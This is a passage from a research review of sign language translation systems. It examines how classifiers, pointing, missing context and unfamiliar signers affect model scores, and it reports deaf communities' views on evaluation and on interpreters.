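The review's estimate that dictionary signs may make up less than 60% of signing goes back to *Using conversational data to determine lexical frequency in British Sign Language* (Fenlon, Schembri and colleagues, 2014), which counted 24,823 signs from spontaneous conversation. *Distribution and duration of signs and parts of speech* (Börstell, Hörberg and Östling, 2016) compared that count with three others. It gives the British share of dictionary signs as 60.3%, so "about 60%" is more accurate than "less than 60%". The other three shares are higher.

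| Kind of sign | British | Swedish | American | Auslan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary signs | 60.3% | 68.3% | 73.1% | 65.0% |
| Pointing | 23.0% | 16.1% | 13.8% | 12.3% |
| Gestures | 8.9% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 6.5% |
| Fingerspelling | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Classifier constructions | 2.3% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 11.0% |
| Signs counted | 24,823 | 44,786 | 4,111 | 63,436 |

In all four languages, pointing is the largest group of signs not found in the dictionary. Classifier constructions are a small group except in Auslan, where they are nearly as common as pointing. The British and American shares of gestures probably differ because the two teams counted different things as gestures. The American count also covers only 27 signers, recorded on commercial videotapes.

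Classifiers are much more common in stories. *Lexical frequency in British Sign Language conversation* (Cormier, Fenlon and colleagues, 2011) reports the American Sign Language and Auslan figures by type of signing, and Börstell and colleagues do the same for Swedish Sign Language.

| Share of signs that are classifier constructions | Formal | Conversation | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.9% | 1.1% | 17.7% |
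| Auslan | 1.6% | 7.3% | 21.4% |
| Swedish | 0.4% (self-introductions) | 1.8% | 14.3% |

The figures for stories may be somewhat high, because the Swedish signers were retelling picture stories and some of the Auslan material was chosen to bring out classifiers. But counting signs understates how much classifiers contribute, since the moving truck counts as one sign but takes a whole English clause to translate.

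People who sign short messages to a phone will probably use few classifiers and a lot of pointing. Someone who describes an accident or retells a film will use many more classifiers. A system tested mainly on conversation or formal speech could translate classifiers badly with little effect on its average score.

### Few tests isolate classifiers

*Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* contains the most direct published test, which uses 150 classifier videos. SHuBERT chose the correct translation for 63% of them, with a margin of error of about eight points. This was its lowest score on any group where it beat chance. The model probably gets some information from classifiers, but not much.

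The pairs mostly don't test the path of the hand. The researchers made each wrong translation by replacing the English word that corresponds to the classifier. In one video the signer asks whether a group of friends is going out, and the wrong translation refers to a single friend. A model could choose correctly from the shape of the hands alone. A pair in which the wrong translation has the truck going downhill would better test whether the model follows movement.

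The results with parts of the signer covered don't settle whether the model uses the position and path of the hands. With the hands covered, the model did no better than chance, although it still received the position of the wrists and therefore the path. Either the model makes little use of the path, or these pairs don't require it. With the face already covered, removing the body points as well lowered accuracy from 59% to 53%. This step takes away the position of the hands. When the researchers retrained the model without these inputs, the same step lowered accuracy from 63% to 58%. We would expect both drops if position helps, but each amounts to fewer than a dozen pairs.

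Evidence about other systems is thinner still. For SL2T it consists of the claws missing from one published translation.

Some tests include classifiers but don't score them. In the BSL test set that *A Tale of Two Languages* introduced, annotators marked 2,569 depicting signs, about one for every 13 glosses. The scoring counts only signs that have a matching English word, so a recogniser isn't penalised for skipping a depicting sign without one.

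New annotations from Lea and colleagues may help. They include classifier labels, but neither recogniser in the team's program is built to detect classifiers. These labels presumably come largely from the program's language model, which gets the English text and could infer a vehicle classifier from a sentence about a truck on a hill. A model trained on such labels would partly be learning from guesses. The nearly 500 videos that an interpreter labelled by hand are more useful, because researchers could use them to measure how often a system detects classifiers.

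### Can a model build up meaning before it translates?

Some researchers have tried to design models that can handle meaning signers create on the spot. Jiang and colleagues motivate their design with the vehicle handshape, which can mean "park", "crash" or "drive" depending on the movement. They argue that translation is therefore closer to reasoning than to matching stretches of video with words. Their system condenses a clip into eight summaries before it writes the translation.

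Their model, SignThought, works in these steps:

1. It groups the frames of the clip into 16 overlapping stretches.
2. It divides the stretches among the eight summaries in roughly equal amounts, so that several summaries don't all cover the same moment. Training encourages the summaries to follow the order of the video.
3. Each summary takes information from the earlier ones. If the signer signs TRUCK early in the clip, this could affect how a later summary represents the vehicle handshape.
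4. The model repeats the process once to refine the summaries, and then begins to write.

On PHOENIX development data, the full model scored 27.5 BLEU-4. Removing the exchange between summaries lowered the score to 26.5, and removing the summaries altogether lowered it to 25.3. The model scored 25.9 with two summaries and 27.1 with ten, both below the full model's score, so adding summaries does not always help.

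The table compares its BLEU-4 scores on test data with the published scores of two earlier systems. C2RL is gloss-free, and VAP uses some weak supervision in place of full glosses. OpenASL is a collection of ASL videos from the web.

| Dataset | SignThought | C2RL | VAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHOENIX | 27.2 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| CSL-Daily | 23.9 | 21.6 | 23.7 |
| How2Sign | 13.4 | 9.4 | 12.9 |
| OpenASL | 19.6 | 13.2 | 21.2 |

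The gains over C2RL are large on the two ASL datasets, but VAP is close behind on three of the four datasets and ahead on OpenASL. SSVP-SLT had also reached 15.5 on How2Sign.

None of these scores shows that SignThought is better at classifiers, because no test separates sentences with classifiers from the rest. An extra processing stage could also raise BLEU-4 by handling word order or long clips better. The team built LC-HKSLT partly to include more context-dependent signing, but the dataset may contain few classifiers. It consists of official briefings, and classifiers made up less than 2% of the signs in formal interviews in ASL and Auslan. SignThought also translates one clip at a time, so it could connect the truck to the vehicle handshape in the same clip but could not find the cabin if the signer placed it in an earlier one.

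### Keeping track of places

Pointing is easier to study than classifiers because its form is simple and it occurs often. In *What's the Point?*, Ranum, Hadfield and Bowden (2026) reused the BSL test set from *A Tale of Two Languages*, which contains six hours of interpreted BBC programmes. The standard scoring leaves out about 3,200 pointing signs, roughly a tenth of all the signs. When they included these signs, the recogniser recovered only 6.1% of them, but its overall word error rate rose only from 69.5% to 70.5%.

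The researchers then added two components without retraining the recogniser. The first is a detector that uses the positions of the hands and upper body to estimate whether each segment is a pointing sign. They trained it on British and German conversations in which linguists had marked the pointing. The second is a memory of the people, things and places that the signer has pointed to so far. It compares the direction, location and path of each new point with the entries in the memory, then adds the point to an existing entry or starts a new one. Both components raise the recogniser's scores for pointing words such as "me", "they" and "there".

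| System | Pointing signs recovered | Word error rate, all signs |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 6.1% | 70.5% |
| With the detector | 61.5% | 69.1% |
| With the detector and the memory | 71.2% | 68.3% |

This is a large gain from a small addition, and it suggests that the recogniser failed on pointing because its training did little to reward learning it. But most of the 71.2% shows only that the system detected a pointing sign. For most of these signs, the annotations don't record what the signer was pointing at, so any pointing word counts as correct. A system that wrote "they" when the signer pointed to herself would get credit. The system also started from sign boundaries that people had checked, and the team seems to have chosen the strength of the two components using the same clips on which it reports results.

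Keeping track of who is who is harder. On conversations from the British corpus, the memory's groupings scored 0.62 on accuracy and 0.44 on F1. A language model produced the reference groupings from transcripts alone, so some mismatches may be the language model's mistakes. Ranum and colleagues report that the memory tends to merge people whom the signer has placed close together and to lose track of someone who returns after a long gap. The detector also confuses "I" with "my", because a finger pointing at the chest is hard to make out from the front. The team leaves classifiers and role shift for future work.

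A signer can keep many people apart by giving each a different place and pointing to it, whereas English has few third-person pronouns. In a story about three women, "she" may be a poor translation of a point, and a translation system would have to write a name that the signer last used several sentences ago.

### What fluent signers miss in a single clip

Most systems translate one clip at a time, and each clip usually corresponds to one sentence of the spoken text. Tanzer, Shengelia and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering Sentence-Level Sign Language Translation*, measured how much people who know the language miss when they see only one clip. Two fluent deaf signers on the research team translated 102 clips from How2Sign, each from a different instructional video. They translated every clip four times, with more context each time.

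| What the signers had | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| The clip alone | 19.8 | 56.6 |
| The clip before it as well | 20.4 | 58.1 |
| The previous clip's English caption as well | 21.1 | 59.4 |
| All the English captions up to that point | 21.5 | 59.5 |

The scores rose by less than three BLEURT points and less than two BLEU points. But for a third of the clips, the signers judged that they had missed key details until they had more context. The problem was a classifier with an unclear referent in 47% of those clips (about 16), missing pronouns or tense in 38%, and rapid fingerspelling in 26%. Some clips had more than one problem.

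In one clip, a signer moves a fist back and forth to show a hand on a joystick, then holds out one arm to represent an aeroplane's wing, with the hand tilting as a flap. Nothing in the clip establishes that the subject is an aeroplane.

Context mattered most for the most natural signing. The signers rated one interpreter's ASL 1.93 out of 2 for naturalness, and 11 of that interpreter's 15 single clips (73%) misled them. They rated another interpreter, who signed close to English word order, 0.64, and only 3 of 22 single clips (14%) misled them. The less natural interpreter's single clips also scored much higher on BLEURT, at 70.0 compared with 45.7. A dataset with much English-influenced signing therefore makes sentence-by-sentence translation look easier than it is for natural ASL.

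The study is small, and the two signers knew its purpose, which could have made them more alert to missing context. It also left out the first clip of each video, where no context is missing, so a third is a slight overestimate for the whole dataset. The captions may have helped the signers guess as well as understand. For signing in general, though, the figure is probably low. How2Sign videos mostly address the viewer directly, and the sample contained no pointing to absent people and no role shift. In a story, each turn of a conversation acted out by role shift could become a separate clip, with nothing in it to identify the speaker.

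The consequences may be worse for training than for testing. If the sample is typical of How2Sign's 35,000 sentences, around 5,000 of them contain a classifier that a fluent signer could not interpret from the clip alone, but the caption still names what the classifier refers to. A model trained on these pairs learns to write "joystick" when it detects a moving fist. This training rewards the guessing described earlier, and the guess will often be right on test clips from similar videos.

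Longer inputs would help, and Tanzer and colleagues point out that nearly all signing datasets began as continuous recordings, so the context exists. Researchers cut up long videos partly because processing them takes a lot of computation. Giving the model the earlier English text takes less, but the text doesn't record where the signer put things. A model could use it to identify a cabin in the story. To connect a point at shoulder height with that cabin, the model also needs the earlier video, or a memory of it.

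## Do models cope with new signers, new dialects and new sentences?

People produce the same dictionary sign differently, and a translation system for the public has to work for signers who are not in its training data. Most published scores don't measure this, because the same few signers appear in both the training and test clips. When researchers held out one signer at a time, the scores of three gloss-free models on German weather forecasts fell by between a third and four fifths.

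### How signers differ

Signers differ in hand size and arm length, and some sign much faster than others. About 10% of signers are left-handed, according to Google DeepMind. They generally mirror the signs, so their dominant hand appears on the opposite side of the picture.

Other differences depend on where and when a person learned to sign. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and many first encounter a sign language at school or later. According to *SIGMA-ASL* (2026), a dataset of 20 beginners, native deaf signers often sign faster than beginners, blend each sign more strongly into the next, use the face more, and choose signs particular to their region or community. Older people may also keep signs that younger ones have dropped.

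Japanese Sign Language varies by region and school, according to *JSL-DC* (2026), a dataset of single signs. Technical vocabulary in ASL varies in a similar way. In an example from *How Pragmatics Shape Articulation* (2025), some schools have a sign for CELL, while people elsewhere spell the word out or use a different sign. Black ASL is a dialect that developed in the segregated schools of the American South. Its signers tend to use two hands for some signs that white signers often make with one, and to sign in a larger space.

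A model has to ignore some variation between signers without ignoring differences that carry meaning. In relaxed signing, for example, many people make forehead signs such as KNOW and THINK somewhat lower. The shift doesn't change their meaning, but THINK and DISAPPOINT differ only in where they are made.

### Holding out one signer at a time

The standard version of PHOENIX has the same nine interpreters in its training and test clips. In *Rethinking Sign Language Translation*, Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues (2025) retrained three gloss-free models on it nine times each. Each time, they tested on one interpreter's clips, used a second interpreter's clips to check progress during training, and trained on the other seven interpreters' clips. They kept the developers' settings for each model. Two of the models took six to seven days per run, or about two months each for all nine runs, which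 helps explain why researchers rarely do this.

The table gives BLEU-4 scores.

| Model | Standard split | Average over nine held-out signers | Lowest and highest signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.44 | 10.53 | 3.59 to 17.30 |
| GASLT | 15.74 | 10.24 | 7.94 to 13.38 |
| SignCL | 22.74 | 4.18 | 2.58 to 5.43 |

The scores after the change are lower in the paper's abstract, but each of those comes from a single signer. On average, GFSLT-VLP and GASLT still end up only about three points above the 7.3 that gloss-free systems averaged when Ranum and colleagues covered the signer's hands and face. SignCL drops from first to last, which contradicts the claim in the paper's appendix that it does best on new signers.

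The translations behind these lower scores can be plausible forecasts that get the weather wrong. When one held-out interpreter signed that a low-pressure system would bring heavy snow and stormy winds, GFSLT-VLP translated this as pleasant spells, showers and thunderstorms, and GASLT translated it as dry weather. When the same interpreter signed that the night would be mostly clear, SignCL output a forecast of rain between Rhineland-Palatinate and Brandenburg.

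### How much of the drop is due to the signer?

Artiaga and colleagues' averages need some care because holding out a different signer also changes the number of clips held out. The interpreters contributed between 47 and 2,191 clips each, but the simple average counts every interpreter equally. Weighting the signers by their clips gives about 9.4 for GFSLT-VLP, 9.5 for GASLT and 3.6 for SignCL, so the simple averages slightly overstate the models' performance.

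The amount of training data also changes, from 5,100 clips when the busiest interpreter is left out to 7,893 when one of the least busy is left out, compared with 7,096 in the standard split. Lost data could explain part of the drop for the busiest interpreter, but not the drop in general. With 7,893 clips, 11% more than the standard split, the models still scored 13.95, 13.38 and 4.79.

Failed training runs are a more serious problem. For one interpreter, nearly all of SignCL's output was a version of "and now the weather forecast for tomorrow, Saturday the twenty-ninth of November". GFSLT-VLP repeated a similar phrase for the interpreter on whom it scored 3.59. GASLT scored 10.07 on that interpreter, close to its average, so the signing can't have been unusually hard to translate. The developers' settings probably no longer worked on the new mix of clips. SignCL scored below 5.5 on every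 interpreter, and much of its failure may have the same cause.

Artiaga and colleagues also don't appear to have retrained the models on the standard split as a control. The standard scores match the ones the models' developers published. Ranum and colleagues got similar scores from the released versions of GFSLT-VLP and SignCL, so those scores are sound, but it is unclear whether Artiaga and colleagues' own training would have reached them.

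GASLT, which gave the steadiest results, lost 35% of its score. GFSLT-VLP lost 51%, or 47% without its failed run. A loss of a third to a half is therefore a better estimate for an unfamiliar signer than SignCL's 82%. But that estimate comes from only nine professional interpreters, all signing television weather forecasts. The loss could well be larger for people whose signing differs more.

### Familiar sentences from unfamiliar people

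When Artiaga and colleagues repeated the experiment on CSL-Daily, SignCL's scores went up instead. On the five signers for whom they finished training, it scored between 35.3 and 79.6 BLEU-4, far above its score on the standard split. They give the standard-split score as 22.62, which looks like a misprint because the ROUGE-L score next to it is lower, and ROUGE-L is normally well above BLEU-4. Ranum and colleagues got 10.9 from the released version.

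CSL-Daily consists of prepared sentences performed in a studio, often the same sentence by several people. Holding out a signer removes that person's clips, but other people's recordings of the same sentences stay in the training data. Depending on which signer was held out, 93% to 100% of the distinct sentences in the test also appeared in training. On PHOENIX, which comes from real broadcasts, the overlap was 1% to 3%.

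A model can score well by matching a new clip to a sentence it has memorised. For one held-out signer, GASLT exactly reproduced "Without water and air, no living thing can survive", which five signers perform in the collection, but it translated a sentence about returning money after a rental as "What sport do you want?" GASLT did badly on CSL-Daily however the researchers split the data, averaging 3.63 for held-out signers and scoring 4.07 on the standard split. The small drop is weak evidence about how well it handles new signers, because its accuracy was already very low on the standard split.

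SignCL's high scores show that it copes with new signers, at least for sentences it has memorised. To pick the right sentence from thousands, it has to recognise roughly the same signing when a new person produces it. It may still fail on new sentences, as Uni-Sign did on Isharah-1000.

Artiaga and colleagues propose that researchers assign each distinct sentence to training or test before they assign any clips. A test that held out both the signer and the sentences would be even stricter. On CSL-Daily, it would use up a lot of training data, because researchers would have to remove every other signer's recordings of the test sentences as well as all of the test signer's recordings.

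### What happens when only the signer's appearance changes?

A new signer looks different and also signs differently. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SignNet-1M*, changed only the look of existing clips and left the signing motion alone. Their software tracks the signer's body, face and hands in each frame and builds a three-dimensional avatar that repeats the movements. They altered the clips in four ways:

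- In 80% of the clips, they moved the virtual camera by up to 30 degrees sideways or 25 degrees up or down, zoomed in or out, or kept the camera moving.
- In 10%, they replaced the background and the lighting.
- In 10%, they gave the avatar another person's appearance and body proportions.
- They then cropped, blurred, recoloured, compressed or slightly changed the speed of most clips.

The table gives BLEU-4 scores on PHOENIX for the gloss-free system SpaMo, as its developers trained it and after retraining on altered clips.

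| Test clips | Ordinary training | Retrained on altered clips |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.49 | 27.78 |
| Camera moved | 7.10 | 18.85 |
| Background and lighting replaced | 4.91 | 12.53 |
| Signer's appearance replaced | 13.06 | 22.04 |
| Cropped, blurred, speed changed and so on | 5.37 | 18.16 |
| All alterations mixed | 7.81 | 18.98 |

SpaMo's score fell by 42% when the signer's appearance was replaced, although the movements were the same. Artiaga and colleagues found a similar loss for truly new signers, but the comparison is loose because the systems and test clips differ. Replacing the signer's appearance lowered the score the least of the four changes. He and colleagues conclude that the variety of signers matters more for robustness than the variety of backgrounds, which is hard to reconcile with the much lower score for new backgrounds.

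Some of the loss probably comes from the artificial video. He and colleagues sorted the camera changes into ten levels of severity, and SpaMo scored 8.31 at the mildest and 6.94 at the most extreme. The mildest level hardly moves the camera, so most of the fall from 22.49 must come from something else the altered clips share, such as the avatar or the blurring. A fairer test of appearance would compare each swapped clip with an avatar of the original signer.

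The swaps mostly preserved the signing. Fourteen native ASL signers compared altered ASL clips with the originals and accepted 94.8% of those with a new signer and over 99% of the rest. They did not check the German clips. SignNet-1M can't be used to test the differences that matter most between dialects or between beginners and fluent signers, because the speed, the choice of signs and the use of the face all come from the original person.

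### Are there gaps between groups of signers?

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to report translation scores by dialect, skin tone, age, handedness or signing skill. A system could work much worse for Black ASL than for the ASL of television interpreters, and the existing tests would not detect it. The available evidence concerns narrower tasks.

*Toward American Sign Language Processing in the Real World* (2023) tests whether handedness affects fingerspelling recognition by mirroring all the left-handed videos, so that every signer appears right-handed, and training a new recogniser. The new recogniser got 76.0% of the letters right, compared with 76.1% for the original. This rules out only a large gap between left-handed and right-handed signers. If one clip in ten showed a left-handed signer and mirroring improved accuracy on those clips by five points, the overall score would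 rise by half a point, not much more than the variation between training runs. Fingerspelling also mostly uses one hand, so the result may not carry over to signs in which the two hands have different roles.

Datasets differ in their share of left-handed signers. Ni and colleagues list OpenASL as 17% left-handed, which is higher than Google DeepMind's estimate for signers in general. They list CopyCat, an older ASL dataset, as right-handed only. Google DeepMind's announcement includes no scores for SL2T on left-handed or one-handed signing.

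The pose-based model released with ASL Citizen, a large collection of single signs, is not equally accurate for male and female signers. Sampling lower-quality videos more often during training narrowed the gap and raised overall accuracy, so video quality may be part of the cause.

Researchers have published only predictions about how skin tone affects these models. *JSL-DC* contains only Japanese participants, and its developers expect models that work from images to do worse on other skin tones and models that work from pose landmarks to be robust. Pose-based models will be robust only if the tracker finds hands and faces equally well on everyone. *Real-Time Multilingual Sign Language Processing* (2024) makes the same assumption about a model trained on mostly white signers in Germany, and states this condition explicitly. These predictions are worth testing because YouTube-SL-25 has too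 few darker-skinned signers.

*SIGMA-ASL* also only predicts that models trained on beginners will do worse on fluent deaf signers. *How Pragmatics Shape Articulation* comes closer to measuring this. It used motion capture to record an instructor and a student repeating biology signs in conversation, and also recorded the same signs in isolation. Existing models, trained mostly on interpreters or single signs, did not generalise to how the signs changed in conversation. However, this is a difference in setting, and the same person can sign differently in a dictionary recording and a chat.

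### What helps with new signers?

Training on more signers probably helps, though nobody has isolated the effect for translation. The best evidence comes from recognising single signs. In *ASL Citizen*, Desai, Berger and colleagues (2023) collected 83,399 videos of 2,731 signs from 52 people, who filmed themselves in varied surroundings. When tested only on people who were not in the training data, their best model named the sign correctly 63% of the time and had the right sign among its first ten guesses 91% of the time.

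*Isolated Sign Language Recognition for Icelandic Sign Language* (2026) shows how much worse models can do with very little data. On a reduced set of signs, the best model got 59.5% of validation clips right and 9.4% of test clips. In most validation clips, the signer had also recorded that sign for the training data, while in the test clips the signer was always new for that sign. With all 849 signs, the figures were 30.4% and 0.8% (about seven clips). The validation clips cover only 79 signs, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of a new signer. ASL Citizen has about 30 videos for each sign, which is the most likely reason its models do so much better, but the two projects also used different models.

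He and colleagues tested a cheaper alternative to recording more signers. Retraining SpaMo on altered clips raised its score by 5.3 points on the original PHOENIX test and by 0.4 on CSL-Daily. On How2Sign, its score rose from 10.1 to 18.5, above the 15.6 that *SignDPO* reached. It is unclear whether the How2Sign training also used ASL clips from other collections, which would have added new signing as well as new appearances. None of the three tests holds out signers, so the gains don't show that the altered clips helped with new signers.

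Pose input is the most common proposal for handling new signers. O'Brien and colleagues write that poses may depend less on the signer. Artiaga and colleagues suggest testing them, but warn that landmarks can still carry traces of who is signing. Landmarks remove clothes, skin and background but keep body proportions, speed and habits of movement.

Results for pose-based models are mixed. In *Studies on Sign Language Retrieval in Low-Resource Dictionary Settings* (2026), a small model that uses only poses ranked the right sign first for 65.4% of clips from 11 new signers in ASL Citizen. That is slightly above Desai and colleagues' 63%, but the tasks differ because this model matched each clip against clips of the other test signers. It did best when it encoded the hands separately from the body. Uni-Sign, which also takes pose input, lost 55% of its score on How2Sign and 47% on CSL-Daily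 under He and colleagues' alterations, while the image-based SpaMo lost 38% on both. Most of those alterations moved the camera, which shifts landmarks as well as pixels.

Signer-disjoint splits, which keep every test signer out of the training data, improve the measurement but don't improve the model. Their effect on scores is well documented. In addition to Artiaga and colleagues' results, *Real-Time Multilingual Sign Language Processing* reports that other researchers re-examined its German model, found lower accuracy on signers missing from the training data, and proposed new splits with no signers shared between training and test data.

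Training on many sign languages has improved translation of new signers. Adding other languages raised Tanzer and Zhang's score on FLEURS-ASL by about six points, and the people in FLEURS-ASL are unfamiliar to any model that has not trained on it. SL2T also gained from joint training, but a model could gain from training on 50 languages and still do badly on one dialect of ASL. Google DeepMind also evaluated SL2T in studies with deaf users, and scores from those studies broken down by dialect, age and handedness would show much of what outside researchers can't yet measure.

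## Who can notice a wrong translation?

In a study with deaf users, researchers can find an error only if someone who knows both languages compares the signing with the text. In everyday use, there may be no such person. The hearing reader gets fluent English but can't check it against the signing. The signer knows what the text should say, but can check it only by reading what is often their second language. Venade (2025), in *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the European Union of the Deaf, argues that for now only deaf people who read the majority language very well are in a good position to use AI systems.

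People who machine-translate an email into a language they don't know face a similar problem, but they can check the result by translating it back. SL2T doesn't translate into signing, so a signer who struggles with written English can't check its output this way.

### A lost headshake

In an invented example, a deaf guest and a hearing host talk through a phone that captions the host's speech and translates the guest's ASL.

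| | What the person says or signs | What the other person reads |
|---|---|---|
| Host | "I'm making the pesto with walnuts." | The same sentence |
| Guest | I EAT WALNUTS, with a headshake ("I don't eat walnuts") | "I eat walnuts." |
| Host | "Perfect, thanks." | The same words |

"Perfect, thanks" is a sensible reply to either sentence, so the guest assumes that the host will leave out the walnuts, and the host adds them. If the host had said "Great, I'll put in extra", the guest would have noticed the mistake. People can notice an error like this only when the reply repeats enough of the content.

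The guest might also have spotted the missing "don't" on the screen. That is easy in a three-word sentence but harder in a long message, when the guest is also holding the phone and watching the host's face. The host could have noticed the headshake, which hearing people use too, but was probably reading the phone. A host who doesn't sign would not have recognized that raised eyebrows meant "if".

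The mistake is plausible. When Karabüklü and colleagues tested SHuBERT on negative ASL sentences, it preferred the positive English version for about one in five. Nobody has published a rate for SL2T. Google's restriction to low-stakes communication would not have prevented the error, because a chat about dinner can seem low-stakes before anyone mentions an allergy.

### How signers repair a misunderstanding

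People in conversation constantly fix small problems by asking "who?", repeating a word or trying another one, which linguists call repair. Wang and Bono (2026) studied a case in Japanese Sign Language. They argue that translation systems are likely to lose the signals that repair depends on.

Their data consists of about 20 seconds of conversation between two deaf adults from Gunma, in Japan. One of them wants to say "anime" and can't find a sign that works. Over seven attempts, the two use a regional sign for comics, fingerspelling and different mouthings. They keep returning to the sign for comics, and the meaning becomes clear when the mouthing changes from "ma-n-ga" (comics) to "a-ni-me". The example covers only one kind of repair, a joint search for a word, and doesn't show one signer asking the other to clarify something.

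Wang and Bono measured how far the mouth opened and how much the right hand moved, then compared the first attempt with the last. The correlation was 0.34 for the hand and −0.17 for the mouth, which they take as evidence that the mouth carried the change in meaning. This evidence is weak, because 0.34 is a low correlation for a hand sign that supposedly stayed the same, and how far a mouth opens doesn't identify a word. Also, according to their table, the other signer made the last attempt, so the comparison reflects differences between two people as well.

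They also ran GFSLT-VLP, one of the gloss-free systems that Ranum and colleagues tested, and compared its internal representations with and without the surrounding conversation. The representation of the last attempt was 75% similar in the two conditions, and that of the first only 18%. They take this as a sign that a successful repair fits the flow of the conversation better. But they didn't score any translations, so the claim that a system would write "manga" for "anime" is a prediction. Wang and Bono acknowledge that one sequence can't show how often such losses happen. Some evidence also goes against the prediction, since systems trained on PHOENIX do seem to pick up mouthed words.

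Their point about scores is more convincing. A translation that gets the whole sentence right except for "manga" would score well on BLEU, although the two signers had made seven attempts at that word. They also warn that a model may merge two signers in the same picture and so lose track of who corrected whom.

Live translation also makes repair harder. *ReSCUE* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps revising its text as more video arrives. Once the full stop at the end of a sentence has stayed in place across revisions, the system makes the sentence final and discards its video. It scored 24.7 BLEU on CSL-Daily with a delay of about 2.4 seconds, close to the 25.6 scored by Uni-Sign, which waits for the whole clip. But if the signer corrects a word after the sentence is final, the correction appears as a new sentence, and the reader has to work out that it replaces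 something. A model that writes clean sentences may also leave out the signer's hesitation, which would have prompted the reader to ask for clarification.

A human interpreter can deal with all this by asking questions. The British Deaf Association (2025) notes in a discussion paper on AI and British Sign Language (BSL) that interpreters train to be active participants who must seek and give clarification when necessary. It quotes a deaf contributor: "If you ask the AI interpreter questions, can they reply?" A translation program could at least ask the signer to repeat a sentence, if it could reliably detect when it was guessing.

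### What do developers know about signing?

Developers could catch errors before release if they understood the signing, but many don't. Kamikubo, Glasser and colleagues surveyed 35 machine learning practitioners and 10 ASL signers for *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI* (2025). Many of the practitioners who had worked on sign language processing rated their own ASL at level 0, meaning they can't function in the language. They have to rely on reference translations and scores, or on colleagues who sign.

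In the same survey, 60% of the practitioners wrongly believed that most deaf people who sign are bilingual. A developer who makes this mistake will expect users to catch bad translations by reading them.

The two groups also wanted different things. Nine of the ten signers prioritized real-time translation from signing into speech. Sign language understanding was the practitioners' most popular topic; 57% of them chose it, but only one signer did. Ten signers are too few to represent ASL users in general, but a nine-to-one split on real-time translation is hard to attribute to chance.

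Kamikubo and colleagues then paired eight ASL experts with eight machine learning experts and had each pair write questions that a project should answer before it starts. The pairs wrote 150 questions. The ASL experts focused on why a project exists, whom it affects and what harm it could do, while the machine learning experts focused on scope, use cases and deliverables. On data collection, the ASL experts asked whom to recruit, and the machine learning experts asked what resources they had.

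The signers named communication as the biggest barrier to working with hearing people. Interpreters are scarce and vary in quality, and written messages lose nuance. So the people best able to find translation errors have trouble joining the teams that could fix them. *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies* (Tang and Piper, 2026) cites an earlier deaf-led review, which found that researchers often build datasets without involving deaf people in interpreting the data or checking its quality.

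Tang and Piper interviewed 13 deaf people in China who make sign language videos for deaf and hearing audiences. The creators combine signing, captions, speech and images so that different viewers can follow, rather than only converting Chinese into signing or the reverse. A captioned video also keeps the signing next to the text, so any bilingual viewer can compare them. SL2T doesn't need to keep the video, so there may be nothing to check its English against afterwards.

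### Hopes and objections

Deaf people's views of the technology are fairly favourable despite its failures, but often conditional. *Nothing about us without us* (Atwell, Bragg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 42 people from five continents between June 2024 and May 2025, of whom 21 were deaf, 12 hard of hearing and nine hearing. When asked whether anyone should develop sign language technologies, 13 of the deaf respondents said yes, one said no and seven gave another answer, typically that it depends on deaf people's involvement.

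Over 80% of the deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents expected services to become more available. Nine people described interpreter shortages or difficulty getting an interpreter, and one said that high fees and poor availability had kept them and their children from getting services. Northeastern University's *Survey finds skepticism of sign language tech among Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing community* reports that respondents with limited access to translation services were more optimistic. Tang and Piper also mention the hope that AI could reduce the work of requesting and coordinating interpreters. Signing a message may also be faster than typing it in a second language.

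The two most common concerns, each chosen by 28 of the 42 respondents, were that hearing people would make the money and that few deaf people would lead or contribute. Poor performance worried 11 of the 21 deaf respondents but only three of the 12 who were hard of hearing, some of whom already got much of what they needed from captions.

Atwell and colleagues, who are all hearing, acknowledge that conducting the survey in writing may have affected comprehension. The written format probably also kept away some of the people who would find it hardest to check a written translation. Those people might have answered less favourably, or more favourably because they would gain the most from a tool that worked.

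Many of the objections came from a fear that institutions would use a cheap tool as a reason not to hire interpreters, and some respondents had seen something similar happen with remote interpreting. One said a hospital had expected a friend with cancer to follow an interpreter on a screen while in extreme pain. That interpreter was human, so the case is not evidence about AI, but it shows how a hospital can count a service as access when the patient can barely use it. De Meulder argues in *Deaf in AI* (2025) that AI tools risk eroding linguistic rights that deaf communities fought hard to win.

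Another objection is that the technology could distort sign languages. The British Deaf Association fears that AI could make BSL grammar more like English or displace regional signs. This worry is mainly about generated signing, but translation into text could have a milder effect. A signer who learns that the phone misses headshakes will start adding the hand sign NOT, and may also drop classifiers or follow English word order to be understood. Translations would then improve without any change to the model, so a test on experienced users would hide the original weakness.

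### Who should judge the output, and where?

The British Deaf Association is neither for nor against AI signing in principle. It wants deaf people in leading roles, including in evaluation, and a national framework for quality and safety. It also wants the technology to work for non-signers, which implies testing both ends of a conversation. A hearing person could read the translation and act on it, and the signer could then judge whether that was what they meant, a test that would have caught the walnut error.

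The association distinguishes recorded material, which people can check before publication, from live interpreting, where any correction has to happen in real time. A good score on recorded clips is therefore not enough to justify live use. The association also asks whether systems would correctly interpret the grammar of someone with a facial difference, so tests should include signers with facial differences.

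The European Union of the Deaf is firmer. In a declaration published in Venade's report, it says that AI must not replace human interpreters in settings such as justice, health, education and employment. It calls for rigorous testing by deaf people who represent the diversity of their communities, and for human review where necessary, especially in high-risk uses. It also demands that signers be able to withdraw their data, and that developers never train on footage of interpreters, including television news. Taken literally, the ban on interpreter footage would exclude PHOENIX, BOBSL and much of the other large-scale data. It would also lead to better tests, because deaf people's own signing is closer to what users produce than interpreted broadcasts are.

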